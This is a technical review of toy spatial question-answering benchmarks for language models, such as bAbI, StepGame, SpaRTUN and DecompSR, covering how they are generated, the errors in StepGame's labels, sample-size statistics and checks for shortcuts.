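# What toy spatial question-answering benchmarks do and do not measure in language models

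## What spatial question-answering benchmarks contain and how they are made

Spatial question answering is the task of answering questions about where things are from a description of a scene, and researchers use it to test language models. Four datasets are widely used for this: the two spatial tasks in the bAbI collection (2015), SpartQA (2021), StepGame (2022) and SpaRTUN (2022), which was released with a smaller companion, ReSQ. The model's input is text only, with no pictures. A program generates most of this text by laying out a small artificial scene, such as letters on a grid or coloured shapes in boxes, and writing sentences about it. Researchers call such a scene a toy environment.

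### Items, relations and hops

Each test case, or item, consists of a story (the description), a question and an answer. In the story of a typical bAbI item, a pink rectangle is below a red square, and the red square is below a blue square. The question is whether the pink rectangle is below the blue square, and the answer is yes.

"Below" is a qualitative relation, which describes position in words rather than measurements, as do "left of", "inside" and "near". Answering the question about the pink rectangle requires both relations in the story. Each stated relation needed to reach the answer counts as one hop, so this is a two-hop item. Researchers write k for the number of hops that a dataset's makers assign to an item. The sentences usually come from templates, which are fixed patterns with gaps that the program fills with object names. "A is above B" is a template with two gaps.

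Words like "left" and "north" also need a frame of reference, the viewpoint or axes that fix what they mean. For example, a person's left changes when the person turns round. The toy datasets use one set of axes for the whole scene, as Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) explain in *SpaRC and SpaRP*, an analysis of how StepGame and SpaRTUN treat space. "North of", "above" and "at 12 o'clock" therefore all stand for the same relation. The scenes are static, and no sentence specifies a time. Even in bAbI's path-finding task, where the question is about a route, the rooms stay in place.

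### Scenes on a grid

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents bAbI, a set of twenty small tasks written at Facebook AI Research. Each task tests one skill as simply as possible, much as programmers test the parts of a program separately. A program generates the stories and questions by simulating a small world of places, objects and characters with fixed rules, like an old text adventure game. It takes each answer from the state of the simulated world, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The vocabulary is about 150 words. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions for each task, and a system passed a task at 95 per cent accuracy, a threshold they call arbitrary.

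Task 17 is about positions. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024) describes how it is made. A program places three coloured shapes one after another on a grid of five by five points, each to the left of, to the right of, above or below a neighbour. Two sentences give the relations for two of the three pairs. Up to eight yes/no questions then ask about the third pair, and the answers come from the shapes' places on the grid.

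In Task 19, the model has to find a path between two rooms. A story typically has five sentences, each placing one room north, south, east or west of another. Two of them make up the path and the other three are irrelevant. For example, if the bathroom is north of the bedroom and the bedroom is north of the hallway, the model should answer "south, south" when asked how to get from the bathroom to the hallway.

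*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) keeps the grid but adds the four diagonal directions, replaces the coloured shapes with letters of the alphabet and includes items that need up to ten hops. To collect the wording, the researchers showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a picture of two objects and asked how they were positioned relative to each other. They discarded the bad answers, showed the good ones to the next round of workers with the instruction not to repeat them, and continued until no new phrasing appeared. They then adapted phrasings for one direction to the others by hand. This produced 23 templates for left and right, 27 for up and down and 26 for the diagonals. Some use a clock face, so that a letter "between 10 and 11" is to the upper left. Later checks found a few of the templates faulty.

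To make an item, the program draws k + 1 different letters from the alphabet and arranges them in a chain. It randomly assigns one of eight directions to each of the k neighbouring pairs. It then picks two letters from the chain for the question, turns each relation into a sentence using a random template, shuffles the sentences and works out the answer from the chain. A chain can double back on itself. If B is to the right of A and C is to the left of B, then C is in the same place as A, so "overlap" is a ninth possible answer. The two letters in the question need not be the ends of the chain, so an item with k = 10 may take fewer than ten hops, as Cohn and Blackwell (2026) point out in *QSTRBench*, a test of formal reasoning about space and time.

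The number of possible items grows quickly with k. For k = 2, there are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to pick three letters in order. Each of the two links has 16 versions, because there are eight directions and the sentence can start from either end ("A is left of B" or "B is right of A"), so the two links together have 16 × 16 = 256. There are six possible questions, because each of the three pairs can be asked about in either order. The two possible sentence orders double the count, but this cancels out because the ordered letter choices count each chain twice, once from each end. The total is 15,600 × 256 × 6, or just under 24 million, compared with 10,400 for k = 1, not counting the choice of templates. Shi and colleagues relied on this growth to keep test items out of the training data. Their training set has 10,000 items for each k from 1 to 5, and their test set has 10,000 for each k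 from 1 to 10.

Shi and colleagues also add noise to the test set, meaning extra sentences that distract the model but don't change the answer. Irrelevant noise attaches new letters to the chain as side branches. Disconnected noise adds a second chain with no link to the main one. Supporting noise adds letters and relations that may create another route between letters of the main chain.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a StepGame item that is short enough to work by hand. Its five sentences, lightly reworded, are:

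1. Q is to the right of O, level with it.
2. Q sits slightly off centre to the top left and M to the bottom right.
3. X and E are next to each other, X on top.
4. O sits at the upper right of E.
5. W is on the right side and below M.

The question is where W lies relative to E. Each direction can be written as a step in grid squares, first across and then up, so "right" is (1, 0), "above" is (0, 1) and "upper-left" is (−1, 1). The search starts with W at (0, 0). W appears only in sentence 5, which places it to the lower right of M, so the step from W to M is (−1, 1). M also appears in sentence 2, which leads to Q, and the search continues this way until it reaches E.

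| Letter | Sentence used | Step from the letter before | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | none (start) | none | (0, 0) |
| M | 5 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Q | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| O | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 2) |
| E | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−4, 1) |

Relative to E, W is therefore at (0, 0) − (−4, 1) = (4, −1), four squares to the right and one down. Only the signs matter for the answer, which is lower-right. The five sentences join six letters in a single chain, X–E–O–Q–M–W, as the generator does for k = 5. W and E are only four links apart, so sentence 3, which links X and E, is not needed.

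### Scenes from pictures

*SPARTQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) builds its stories from images in NLVR, an earlier collection in which each image shows three boxes (called blocks in the dataset) with coloured shapes inside. NLVR includes a record of where every shape is. A program picks some boxes and shapes at random, computes the relations between the shapes from that record and makes up the relations between the boxes. A grammar then turns these facts into sentences. Its basic rule joins an article, an object, the word "is", a relation, and a second article and object. Another rule describes an object by its size, colour and shape, which gives sentences such as "the big black shape is above the medium triangle". The description can also include a relation, as in "the object that is to the right of the medium triangle", so the reader has to work out which object the sentence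 is about. The average story has nine sentences.

The four kinds of question ask for the relation between two objects, the box that holds an object, a choice between two objects, and a yes/no answer. The program works out the answers by applying rules to the relations in the story. For example, if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C, and if A is left of B, then B is right of A. Yes/no questions have a third answer, "do not know", because some details are deliberately left out of the stories. If a blue circle is above a triangle and a square is to the left of that triangle, the square may or may not be to the left of the circle, since the circle could also be to the left of the triangle.

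Mirzaee and colleagues also had two student volunteers write stories and questions by hand for some of the images. This took about 100 hours and produced some 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, a part of the dataset they call SpartQA-Human. An expert scored 92 per cent on 100 of its test questions.

Shapes and boxes have a size, so one can touch, overlap or contain another. The usual tool for such cases is RCC-8, the eight-relation version of the Region Connection Calculus. A qualitative calculus is a formal system with a small set of relations and rules for reasoning with them. In RCC-8 exactly one of these relations holds between any two regions A and B:

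- DC (disconnected): A and B do not touch.
- EC (externally connected): they touch at the edge without overlapping.
- PO (partially overlapping): they share some area, and each also has area of its own.
- EQ (equal): they cover the same area.
- TPP (tangential proper part): A is inside B and touches B's edge from within.
- NTPP (non-tangential proper part): A is inside B, clear of the edge.
- TPPi: the converse of TPP, with B inside A and touching A's edge.
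- NTPPi: the converse of NTPP, with B inside A, clear of the edge.

Besides taking converses, a solver can compose two relations, which means working out what they jointly imply. If A is inside B and B is disconnected from C, then A is disconnected from C. Often a composition leaves several possibilities. For example, if A is disconnected from B and B from C, any of the eight relations may hold between A and C.

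*Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2022) extends SpartQA into SpaRTUN, a dataset that starts from the same images and uses every RCC-8 relation except "equal", along with near, far and six directions. In a random subset of the scenes, the program that generates the data changes left and right to behind and in front, which adds depth that flat drawings lack. It then treats each scene as a network, with objects and boxes as nodes and relations as links, and looks for paths between nodes. A symbolic solver, which applies logical rules to relations written in a formal notation, checks whether the links in a path together fix a relation between its two ends. The program builds questions from the paths with the most links and excludes those with only one, so every question needs more than one hop. It puts the links of each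 chosen path into the story, with some further facts to make the item harder.

One of the solver's rules infers the direction between two objects from the direction between their containers. If A is inside X, X is in front of Y, and Y contains B, then A is in front of B. In a sample item, a yellow apple is in box two, box two is west of box three, and a yellow watermelon is in box three, so by the same rule the apple is west of the watermelon. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi also gave the program a larger vocabulary than SpartQA's, so that one relation can be expressed as "above", "over" or "north of".

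The same story can lead to different answers in StepGame and SpaRTUN. Rizvi and colleagues give the example "A is left of B and B is above C". In StepGame, "left of" means one step to the left on the same row, so A is to the upper left of C. In SpaRTUN, objects have a size and a sentence need not state every relation between them, so A could also be higher or lower than B, and the direction between A and C cannot be determined. Rizvi and colleagues consider each conclusion valid under its benchmark's assumptions.

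Unlike all of these, ReSQ is built on descriptions of real pictures, which Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi took from an earlier corpus of human-written text, MSPRL. Three student volunteers spent 210 hours writing at least four yes/no questions for each description, and another student removed the incorrect ones. In one story, a grey car is parked in front of a grey house that has plants on its balcony, and the correct answer to "Are the plants in front of the car?" is no. Some questions also require common knowledge, for example that a lamp hanging on the ceiling is above everything else in the room. People who answered a sample of 100 questions got 90 per cent right.

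| Dataset | Scene behind the story | Relations | Answers | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 17 | three shapes on a 5 × 5 grid | 4 directions | yes, no | 1,000 |
| bAbI 19 | connected rooms | 4 directions | a sequence of directions | 1,000 |
| StepGame | chain of k + 1 letters on a grid | 8 directions and overlap | one of 9 relations | 100,000 |
| SpartQA (generated) | shapes in boxes | directions, distance, touching, containing | by question type | about 15,000 in each of two test sets |
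| SpartQA-Human | shapes in boxes | the same, in people's own wording | by question type | 510 |
| SpaRTUN | shapes or fruit in boxes | 6 directions, near and far, 7 of the RCC-8 relations | yes/no, or all relations that hold | 6,023 |
| ReSQ | real pictures | whatever the descriptions contain | yes, no | 610 |

### What the makers said a score would show

Weston and colleagues presented the bAbI tasks as prerequisites for "any system that aims to be capable of conversing with a human". They argued that a system that fails a task will probably also fail on real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that passes them all is not necessarily close to full reasoning. They wanted the tasks to complement real data, not replace it.

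Later makers tied their datasets more closely to applications. Mirzaee and colleagues, who presented SpartQA as more realistic than bAbI, listed navigation by spoken or written instructions, dialogue systems and clinical analysis among the tasks that need spatial reasoning. Shi and colleagues motivated StepGame with autonomous navigation, dialogue about a shared scene and robots that handle objects, and wrote that a conversational assistant must be able to infer where things are from text alone. They designed StepGame to test spatial reasoning explicitly, and assumed that a model trained on clean stories that then errs on noisy ones has not learned to infer spatial relations. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi built SpaRTUN mainly as training material and proposed ReSQ as a test of models in realistic situations.

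Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take a test score to mean. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to justify tests of things like personality that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For StepGame, the phenomenon is multi-hop spatial reasoning in text, the task is the shuffled chain of letters, the metric is the share of correct answers, and the claim varies from reader to reader. The paper's review of 445 language model benchmarks found that 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

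A good score on a toy dataset could support four different claims. The weakest is that the model can parse relations, meaning it can read a sentence such as "O sits at the upper right of E" and identify which object is where. Single sentences are enough to test this. Li and colleagues gave 200 of them to models of the GPT-3 generation in their StepGame experiments for *Advancing Spatial Reasoning*, and text-davinci-003 got two wrong.

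Combining relations in text means finding the relevant sentences, putting them in order and adding up the steps, and it takes more evidence to show that a model can do this. When GPT-3 Davinci did the whole task, it answered 77 per cent of StepGame items correctly at one hop and 22 per cent at ten. When Li and colleagues used Davinci only to parse the text and passed the relations to a symbolic solver, 998 of 1,000 answers were correct. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a high score for a model and solver together is still evidence only that the model can parse, because the solver combines the relations.

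Someone might also claim that the model reasons about space generally, whatever the objects, relations and wording. Social scientists call an ability like this a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks that share a construct should agree to some degree, and that agreement should be at least partly specific to them, which a single dataset cannot show. For spatial reasoning, models that do well on StepGame should also tend to do well on SpaRTUN, and scores on those two should be more closely correlated with each other than either is with scores on, say, an arithmetic test.

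The final claim is that the model can handle real tasks, such as following directions through a building or telling a robot which cup to pick up. This matters most to anyone who wants to use the model, and the navigation and dialogue examples in the StepGame paper suggest it. Bean and colleagues use the term ecological validity for a test's relevance to real-world settings, and predictive validity for how well it forecasts later performance. Evidence for either requires running the same models on the real task and comparing the results with their benchmark scores.

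## Checking that the answer key is right and the test large enough

A faulty answer key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly and can raise the scores of models that have learned its mistakes. Both happened with StepGame. Yang, Ishay and Lee noticed the problem in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) while testing GPT-3 as a parser for a symbolic solver, a combination that Li and colleagues later reused. They compared the combination's answers with the dataset's labels (its answer key) on 1,000 items, 100 for each k from 1 to 10. They read the 108 items where the two disagreed and found that the label was wrong in 107. In the other, GPT-3 had misread a sentence about a clock face. One of the mislabeled items has the story "J and Y are horizontal and J is to the right of Y" and asks where Y is relative to J. The label is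 "right", but the correct answer is "left".

This audit takes little work, because someone has to read only the items on which the two answers differ. The same method's answers matched every label in bAbI's two spatial tasks. In CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships, the method found 16 wrong labels among 400 items, even after CLUTRR's makers had corrected some errors. But it does not reveal the cause of an error, and it misses faulty stories whose labels happen to be right.

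### How the stories and labels came apart

Li and colleagues traced the StepGame errors to the templates that turn relations into sentences. The program computes each answer from its chain of relations, not from the sentences. If a template is listed under the wrong relation, the story describes a different scene from the one used to compute the label, and no later step compares the two.

Li and colleagues checked all 214 templates in StepGame's published code and found 14 faulty entries. In nine of these, the two letters are the wrong way round. For "A is to the right of B", for example, the program can pick "B and A are horizontal and B is to the right of A". Swapping the letters repairs an item like this. The other five entries come from four wordings, which leave no way to repair existing items:

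- One has a fixed letter where a gap should be, so it always begins "Object A is above object", whichever letter the program has drawn.
- One uses the same letter twice, which gives sentences such as "I is diagonally left and above I".
- One places a letter to the right of and above another at 45 degrees. This is correct for upper-right, but the wording also appears under lower-right and upper-left.
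- One places a letter at 10 o'clock, which is correct for upper-left, but the wording also appears under lower-left.

Li and colleagues suspect poor quality control of the crowd workers' answers. The 45-degree sentence suggests another cause. Shi and colleagues adapted phrasings from one direction to the others by hand, and someone who copied the sentence but forgot to change "right" or "above" would produce this error.

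### From 14 templates to half of the test

The damage grows with the length of the story. Suppose a share e of all sentences is faulty and the program picks each sentence independently. The chance that one sentence is sound is 1 − e, and the chance that all k sentences are sound is (1 − e)^k. The share of stories with at least one faulty sentence is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k.

In the clean set, which has no distracting sentences, each story at k = 1 is one sentence long, so e is the share of faulty items that Li and colleagues found there, 7.64 per cent. This is higher than 14 in 214, or 6.5 per cent, probably because a search for the 45-degree and 10 o'clock wordings also finds sentences that use them correctly. With this value of e, the formula closely predicts the share of faulty items among longer stories.

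| k | Predicted for the clean set | Found in the clean set | Found in the set with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64% | 7.64% | 20.43% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 15.03% | 30.19% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 32.54% | 57.13% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 54.29% | 74.21% |

Distracting sentences raise the share by making the stories longer. By the same formula, a share of 74.21 per cent corresponds to stories of about 17 sentences.

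A faulty sentence does not always change the answer. Suppose the program places B to the right of A and C above B, but a swapped template puts B to the left of A. If the question is where C lies relative to A, the label is upper-right, and a model that follows the text will answer upper-left and be marked wrong. If the question is about C and B, the swapped sentence does not affect the answer.

Li (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted the sentences needed to answer each clean test item. At k = 10 the average is 4.03, and only 181 of the 10,000 items need all ten. Combined with the formula, these counts imply that about 26 per cent of ten-hop items have a faulty sentence on the path to the answer, roughly half of the 54.29 per cent that have one anywhere.

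Some of these items also keep their answer, because it depends only on the signs of the final coordinates. In the worked example from the previous section, W is four squares to the right of E and one down. If a swapped template had put Q to the left of O, W would be two squares to the right and one down, which is still lower-right. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this. They used the set with distracting sentences, in which 74.21 per cent of ten-hop items contain a faulty sentence. Their method still agreed with the label on 88.3 per cent of the 1,000 ten-hop items they tested.

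### What the errors did to published scores

A model that understood every sentence would have scored only about 90 per cent on the original StepGame items. At one hop, Yang and colleagues' method scored 92.6 per cent, while SynSup, a model trained on SpaRTUN and then on StepGame, scored 98.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute SynSup's lead to the wrong labels. The same templates produced the training and test items, so SynSup had learned to repeat the mistakes. It also led at two and three hops, and ranking the two systems by score alone would have put them in the wrong order.

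In the earlier work, 10.7 per cent of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and these explained 107 of the 108 disagreements. Li and colleagues mistakenly write that the earlier work attributed 10.7 per cent of the inaccuracies to the data. When they ran the same method on repaired items, it answered 998 of 1,000 correctly, and both errors came from GPT-3 misreading a sentence.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) made the repaired set in *SpatialLM-StepGame* with a script that removes every item containing a faulty template. At ten hops, the script removes more than half of the original clean items and about three quarters of those with distracting sentences. This may also skew the remaining set, because four of the faulty templates are for "right" and none are for "left", so stories with "right" sentences are more likely to be removed.

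Li reports that the templates themselves were not correct until after the audit appeared in 2024. A StepGame score could therefore come from the original items, the repaired set or new items made with the corrected templates, so a paper needs to state which it used. Cohn and Blackwell consider the original results hard to interpret because of the template errors.

### Labels that are right on only one reading

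Even when the templates are sound, a label can be wrong if the question does not identify its objects clearly. The first test item in SpaRTUN asks, "Is a medium yellow apple to the south of a fruit?" The program computed the label, "no", for one particular yellow apple and one particular orange apple. But the story has two medium yellow apples and several other fruits, and Li shows a layout that fits the text and makes the answer "yes". The program treats "the", "a" and "all" as interchangeable, so in another item "all midsize green rectangles" refers to only one of the four in the story. SpaRTUN's solver cannot detect these errors because it works on the formal relations, not the finished question.

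A label can also depend on a convention that the model hasn't been told. In one bAbI item, a red sphere is above a yellow square and a triangle is to the left of the square. On bAbI's grid, this places the triangle below the sphere. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, replied that there was not enough information, which is a fair answer if "left of" doesn't imply the same height. Li tested the model on the 632 distinct questions in Task 17's test set. It scored 40.35 per cent when she counted such replies as wrong and 62.66 per cent when she counted them as "no". Tests that rely on this convention should therefore explain the grid in their instructions.

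### How many items a score needs

A model's score on a sample of items usually differs from the score it would get on every possible item. If the true accuracy is p and the sample has n items, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 per cent of sample scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, this range extends 18 percentage points either way with 30 items, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000.

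Earlier studies had used only 30 or 100 items for each k, so Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 30, 100 and 1,000 repaired items. With 1,000 items, accuracy fell steadily as k rose from 1 to 10. With 30 or 100, the trend was less regular, and accuracy sometimes rose as the items got harder.

A small sample can also reverse a comparison, as Li's scores for Llama-3-8B on the original and repaired items show.

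| k | Original, 100 items | Repaired, 100 items | Original, 1,000 items | Repaired, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| 2 | 34% | 33% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| 6 | 23% | 13% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

At six hops, repairing the labels seems to lower the model's score by ten points on 100 items, but on 1,000 items the score rises slightly. The gain at one hop is about as large as expected. If 7.64 per cent of the original labels were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 66.2 per cent would score about 61 per cent on them, close to the 62.6 per cent that Li measured. At ten hops the model is nearly always wrong, so bad labels make almost no difference.

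GPT-4, now several generations old, got 25 per cent of ten-hop items right in the experiments of Li and colleagues. This result rests on 20 items, of which it answered five correctly. For samples this small, the Wilson interval is a better guide than the rule above. With z = 1.96, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

GPT-4 answered 5 of 20 StepGame questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 11 to 47 per cent. Picking at random from StepGame's nine answers would get five or more right about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-4 did better than chance.

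The drop from one hop to ten is much more certain. GPT-4 got all 20 one-hop items right, with an interval of 84 to 100 per cent. The changes in between are less reliable. Its score rose from 25 per cent at six hops to 40 per cent at seven, but that is a difference of three items. When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to search first for the chain of letters linking the two in the question, it got 19 of 20 ten-hop items right, with an interval of 76 to 99 per cent, so 20 items were enough to show that the method helped.

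The number of items in a file can overstate the size of a test. Task 17 of bAbI has 1,000 test questions, but they come from only 125 stories, and Li counted 632 after removing duplicates. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 independent items is too narrow. Running the same items several times does not solve this, because repeated runs measure the randomness of the model's answers but not the effect of having chosen those items. For example, Li ran Llama-3 ten times on the same 100 items at each of several temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), and the scores varied more at higher temperatures.

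To bring the margin down to m, a tester needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² items. At 50 per cent accuracy, that is 385 items for a margin of five points and 1,068 for three. A test that reports a separate score for each k needs this many at every k. A program can generate as many items as needed, so most of the computation goes into running the model.

### Generating items that are correct from the start

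Generating items that are correct by construction and checking them with a separate solver is better than repairing a dataset. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) did this for a successor to StepGame in *DecompSR*. The check works only if whatever translates the sentences for the solver does not rely on the generator's list of templates. If that list puts a sentence that means "left" under "right", a translator that uses it will turn the sentence back into "right", and the solver's answer will match the wrong label. Yang and colleagues could find StepGame's errors because GPT-3 worked from the wording of each sentence.

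People can also introduce errors when they copy out the rules for combining relations. Cohn and Blackwell prefer formal systems that open-source software already supports, so they can take the answers from the software instead of typing them in from papers.

Before generating any items, the program can check that every template has a gap for each of the two objects and that no wording appears under two different relations. These checks would have caught all four wordings that Li and colleagues could not repair. Finding the nine templates with swapped letters requires reading them, which is a small job with 214 templates. Developers can fill each template with two letters, ask several people or models who have not seen the list where one letter is relative to the other, and compare their answers with the relation the template is listed under.

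## Checking whether items can be answered without spatial reasoning

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Correcting the answer key does not remove shortcuts, so testers have to look for them separately. The easiest method is to hide part of each item and check whether the model still scores well.

### Hiding part of the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tried this on all twenty bAbI tasks. They trained a small neural network on the full items, then on items where each question kept its answer but came with a random story, and then on items where each story kept its answer but came with a random question. Three of the tasks, two spatial and one about the sizes of objects, gave these results:

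| bAbI task | Full item | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, positions | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| 18, sizes | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 19, path-finding | 30% | 10% | 21% |

The network could answer the questions in Task 18 with little use of the story, probably because the objects keep the same relative sizes from one story to the next.

Task 17 is harder to interpret because the network scored only 57 per cent even with the full item. The answers are yes or no, so its score of 48 per cent is no better than chance, and neither half of the item was enough for this network to find the answer. But a network that has barely learned a task is a poor test for shortcuts, because a stronger one might use a clue that it missed. When Shi and colleagues trained six other networks on Task 17, all scored above 97 per cent.

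If a route in Task 19 has two steps and doesn't turn straight back, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible answers, so guessing without reading the story is right about 8 per cent of the time. Given only the question, the network scored barely above that. Given only the story, it scored 21 per cent, perhaps because a story with five connections contains only some of the 12 routes.

Hiding the input does not reveal memorised items, because a model needs the whole item to reproduce a memorised answer. Shi and colleagues found that 23.2 per cent of Task 17's test items also appear in its training data. For Task 19, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found 80.2 per cent of these test pairs in the training data. The training and test items also use the same object names, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which new names sharply reduced accuracy. In StepGame,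 the overlap is 1.09 per cent, all of it from one-hop items.

These counts apply to networks trained on the datasets themselves. A language model has already learned from a huge body of text that may include bAbI and StepGame, and an outside tester usually can't check whether it does. The tester can address this by generating new items with the programs that produced the datasets.

Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, ask a language model which sentences in each item's story its answer rests on. They then show it only those sentences to see whether it gives the same answer. Next, they remove those sentences from the story to see whether it replies that it doesn't know. A model that keeps answering without its evidence is guessing or using some other cue. They also reverse the question, because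 a model that puts B to the upper left of A should put A to the lower right of B. A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong, for example by misreading the same sentence in the same way each time.

### Counting the hops that a question needs

In StepGame, the program picks the two letters in the question at random from a chain of k + 1 letters, so they are often close together. Shi and colleagues say that the distance between the two letters determines the number of hops, but they and later researchers report scores by k.

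The average distance is easy to work out. A chain of k + 1 letters has k(k + 1)/2 pairs, and k + 1 − d of them are d links apart. Adding up the distances of all the pairs gives k(k + 1)(k + 2)/6, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the average:

(k + 2)/3.

A chain with k = 2 links has three pairs, A–B, B–C and A–C, with distances of 1, 1 and 2, so the average distance is 4/3. For k = 10, the average is 4. Only one of the 55 pairs in a ten-link chain joins the two ends, so about 182 of 10,000 items should need all ten hops. Li counted the real test items and found almost exactly this, with an average distance of 4.03 and 181 items that need all ten hops. Ten of the 55 pairs are direct neighbours, and 27 are three or fewer links apart, so about half of the "ten-hop" items need at most three hops.

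McPheat and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to loops in earlier datasets, which could hide the true number of steps. But loops matter less than the choice of letters. If a chain doubles back so that two letters share a square, a reader can discover this only by adding up the steps between them, which takes as many sentences as it would without the loop.

The random choice of letters changes what a low score means. Suppose a model can answer only when a single sentence mentions both letters in the question, and otherwise picks one of the nine answers at random. A share 2/(k + 1) of the pairs are neighbours, so the model would score

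2/(k + 1) + (1 − 2/(k + 1))/9.

The table compares this with the scores that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo without special prompting. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 62 per cent of one-hop items right, so the first term in its predicted scores is multiplied by 0.62.

| k | Average hops needed | GPT-4, predicted | GPT-4, measured | Turbo, predicted | Turbo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
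| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 70% | 70% | 45% | 43% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 56% | 55% | 37% | 30% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 47% | 45% | 31% | 35% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 41% | 40% | 28% | 29% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 37% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| 7 | 3.0 | 33% | 40% | 24% | 29% |
| 8 | 3.3 | 31% | 35% | 22% | 31% |
| 9 | 3.7 | 29% | 35% | 21% | 16% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 27% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

From k = 2 to k = 10, GPT-4 averaged 41 per cent, matching the prediction, and Turbo averaged 29 per cent against a prediction of 28. GPT-3 Davinci scored below the prediction from k = 2 to k = 5 and close to it at k = 6 and k = 10. GPT-4 answered only 20 items at each k, and a model that sometimes combines two relations and sometimes misreads one could get similar scores. Still, GPT-4's score of 25 per cent at k = 10 is no evidence that it could combine relations at all when it had to answer directly.

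Higher scores also need careful interpretation. A model that correctly answered every question of up to three hops and guessed the rest would score about 55 per cent at k = 10, even though it never combined more than three relations.

### Finding the step where models fail

Li and colleagues scored 100 per cent on the repaired StepGame at every k without using a language model. Their program compares each sentence with the list of templates, so that "J is at O's 6 o'clock" becomes the formal statement below(J, O). A symbolic solver from Yang and colleagues then gives each relation a step on the grid and adds the steps up, as in the worked example with W and E. The program fails on any wording that isn't on its list, so it is not a general solution, but it shows that the dataset only requires a system to read the sentences, find the chain between the two letters and add the steps.

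Davinci misread only two of 200 single sentences, so reading was not what stopped the GPT models. To test whether the search for a chain of links was the problem, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 build the chain first. The prompt lists the starting letter, the target and all the unused links. In the worked example, these are W, E and the links Q–O, Q–M, X–E, O–E and W–M. GPT-4 proposes ways to extend the chain, then rates whether each can still reach the target as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The procedure keeps the best three chains at each step and stops when one reaches the target. A model then follows the finished chain, restates each relation in simple words and adds its step to the running coordinates.

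The researchers also tried the coordinate method alone, with the model finding its own way through the sentences. At k = 10, the results were:

| Model | Direct answer | Coordinates, step by step | GPT-4 builds the chain first, then coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 22% | 32% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 24% | 35% |

GPT-4's scores, and all those in the last column, come from 20 items each.

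StepGame seems to measure mainly the search through shuffled sentences in GPT-4, whose score nearly quadrupled once it searched first and then calculated. The results for Davinci and Turbo are evidence that this doesn't hold for every model. They received GPT-4's finished chains, so they had no searching left to do, but they still got only half and about a third of the items right, respectively. Davinci could read the sentences, so it must have failed mostly while restating and adding. Li and colleagues suspect that the length of the prompt also held Turbo back.

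Some of GPT-4's rise from 25 to 65 per cent may also come from a rule in the coordinate prompts rather than from the search. These prompts assign each relation a fixed step, which implies that neighbouring letters are always the same distance apart. The plain prompt lists the possible answers and explains clock and compass directions, but doesn't mention distance. Suppose A is to the right of B, and C is to the upper left of A. With equal steps, C is directly above B. Without that rule, C could also be to the upper left or upper right of B. Half of the 64 possible pairs of steps in a two-hop StepGame question are ambiguous in this way without the rule, because the second step partly or wholly undoes the first.

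Rajpal and colleagues used a program to do both the searching and the adding. The model extracts the relations from the story, the program places the objects on a grid, and the model answers from the grid. This improved results by up to 42 per cent on StepGame, but by at most 8 per cent on SpaRTUN and 5 per cent on ReSQ. ReSQ's questions need no more than two hops, so there is little layout to work out. Its difficulty probably comes more from the human-written descriptions and the common knowledge some questions require.

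### Longer chains and invented words in DecompSR

DecompSR, which McPheat and colleagues built as a successor to StepGame, sets the number of hops each question needs. The program takes a random walk of k steps on a grid without returning to any square, and the question is always about the two ends, so an item with k = 10 needs ten hops. The longest chains have 100 hops. The two ends are never on the same square, so there are eight possible answers instead of StepGame's nine. The dataset has 5.2 million items, but the researchers used 200 at each k for most of their tests, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way at 50 per cent accuracy.

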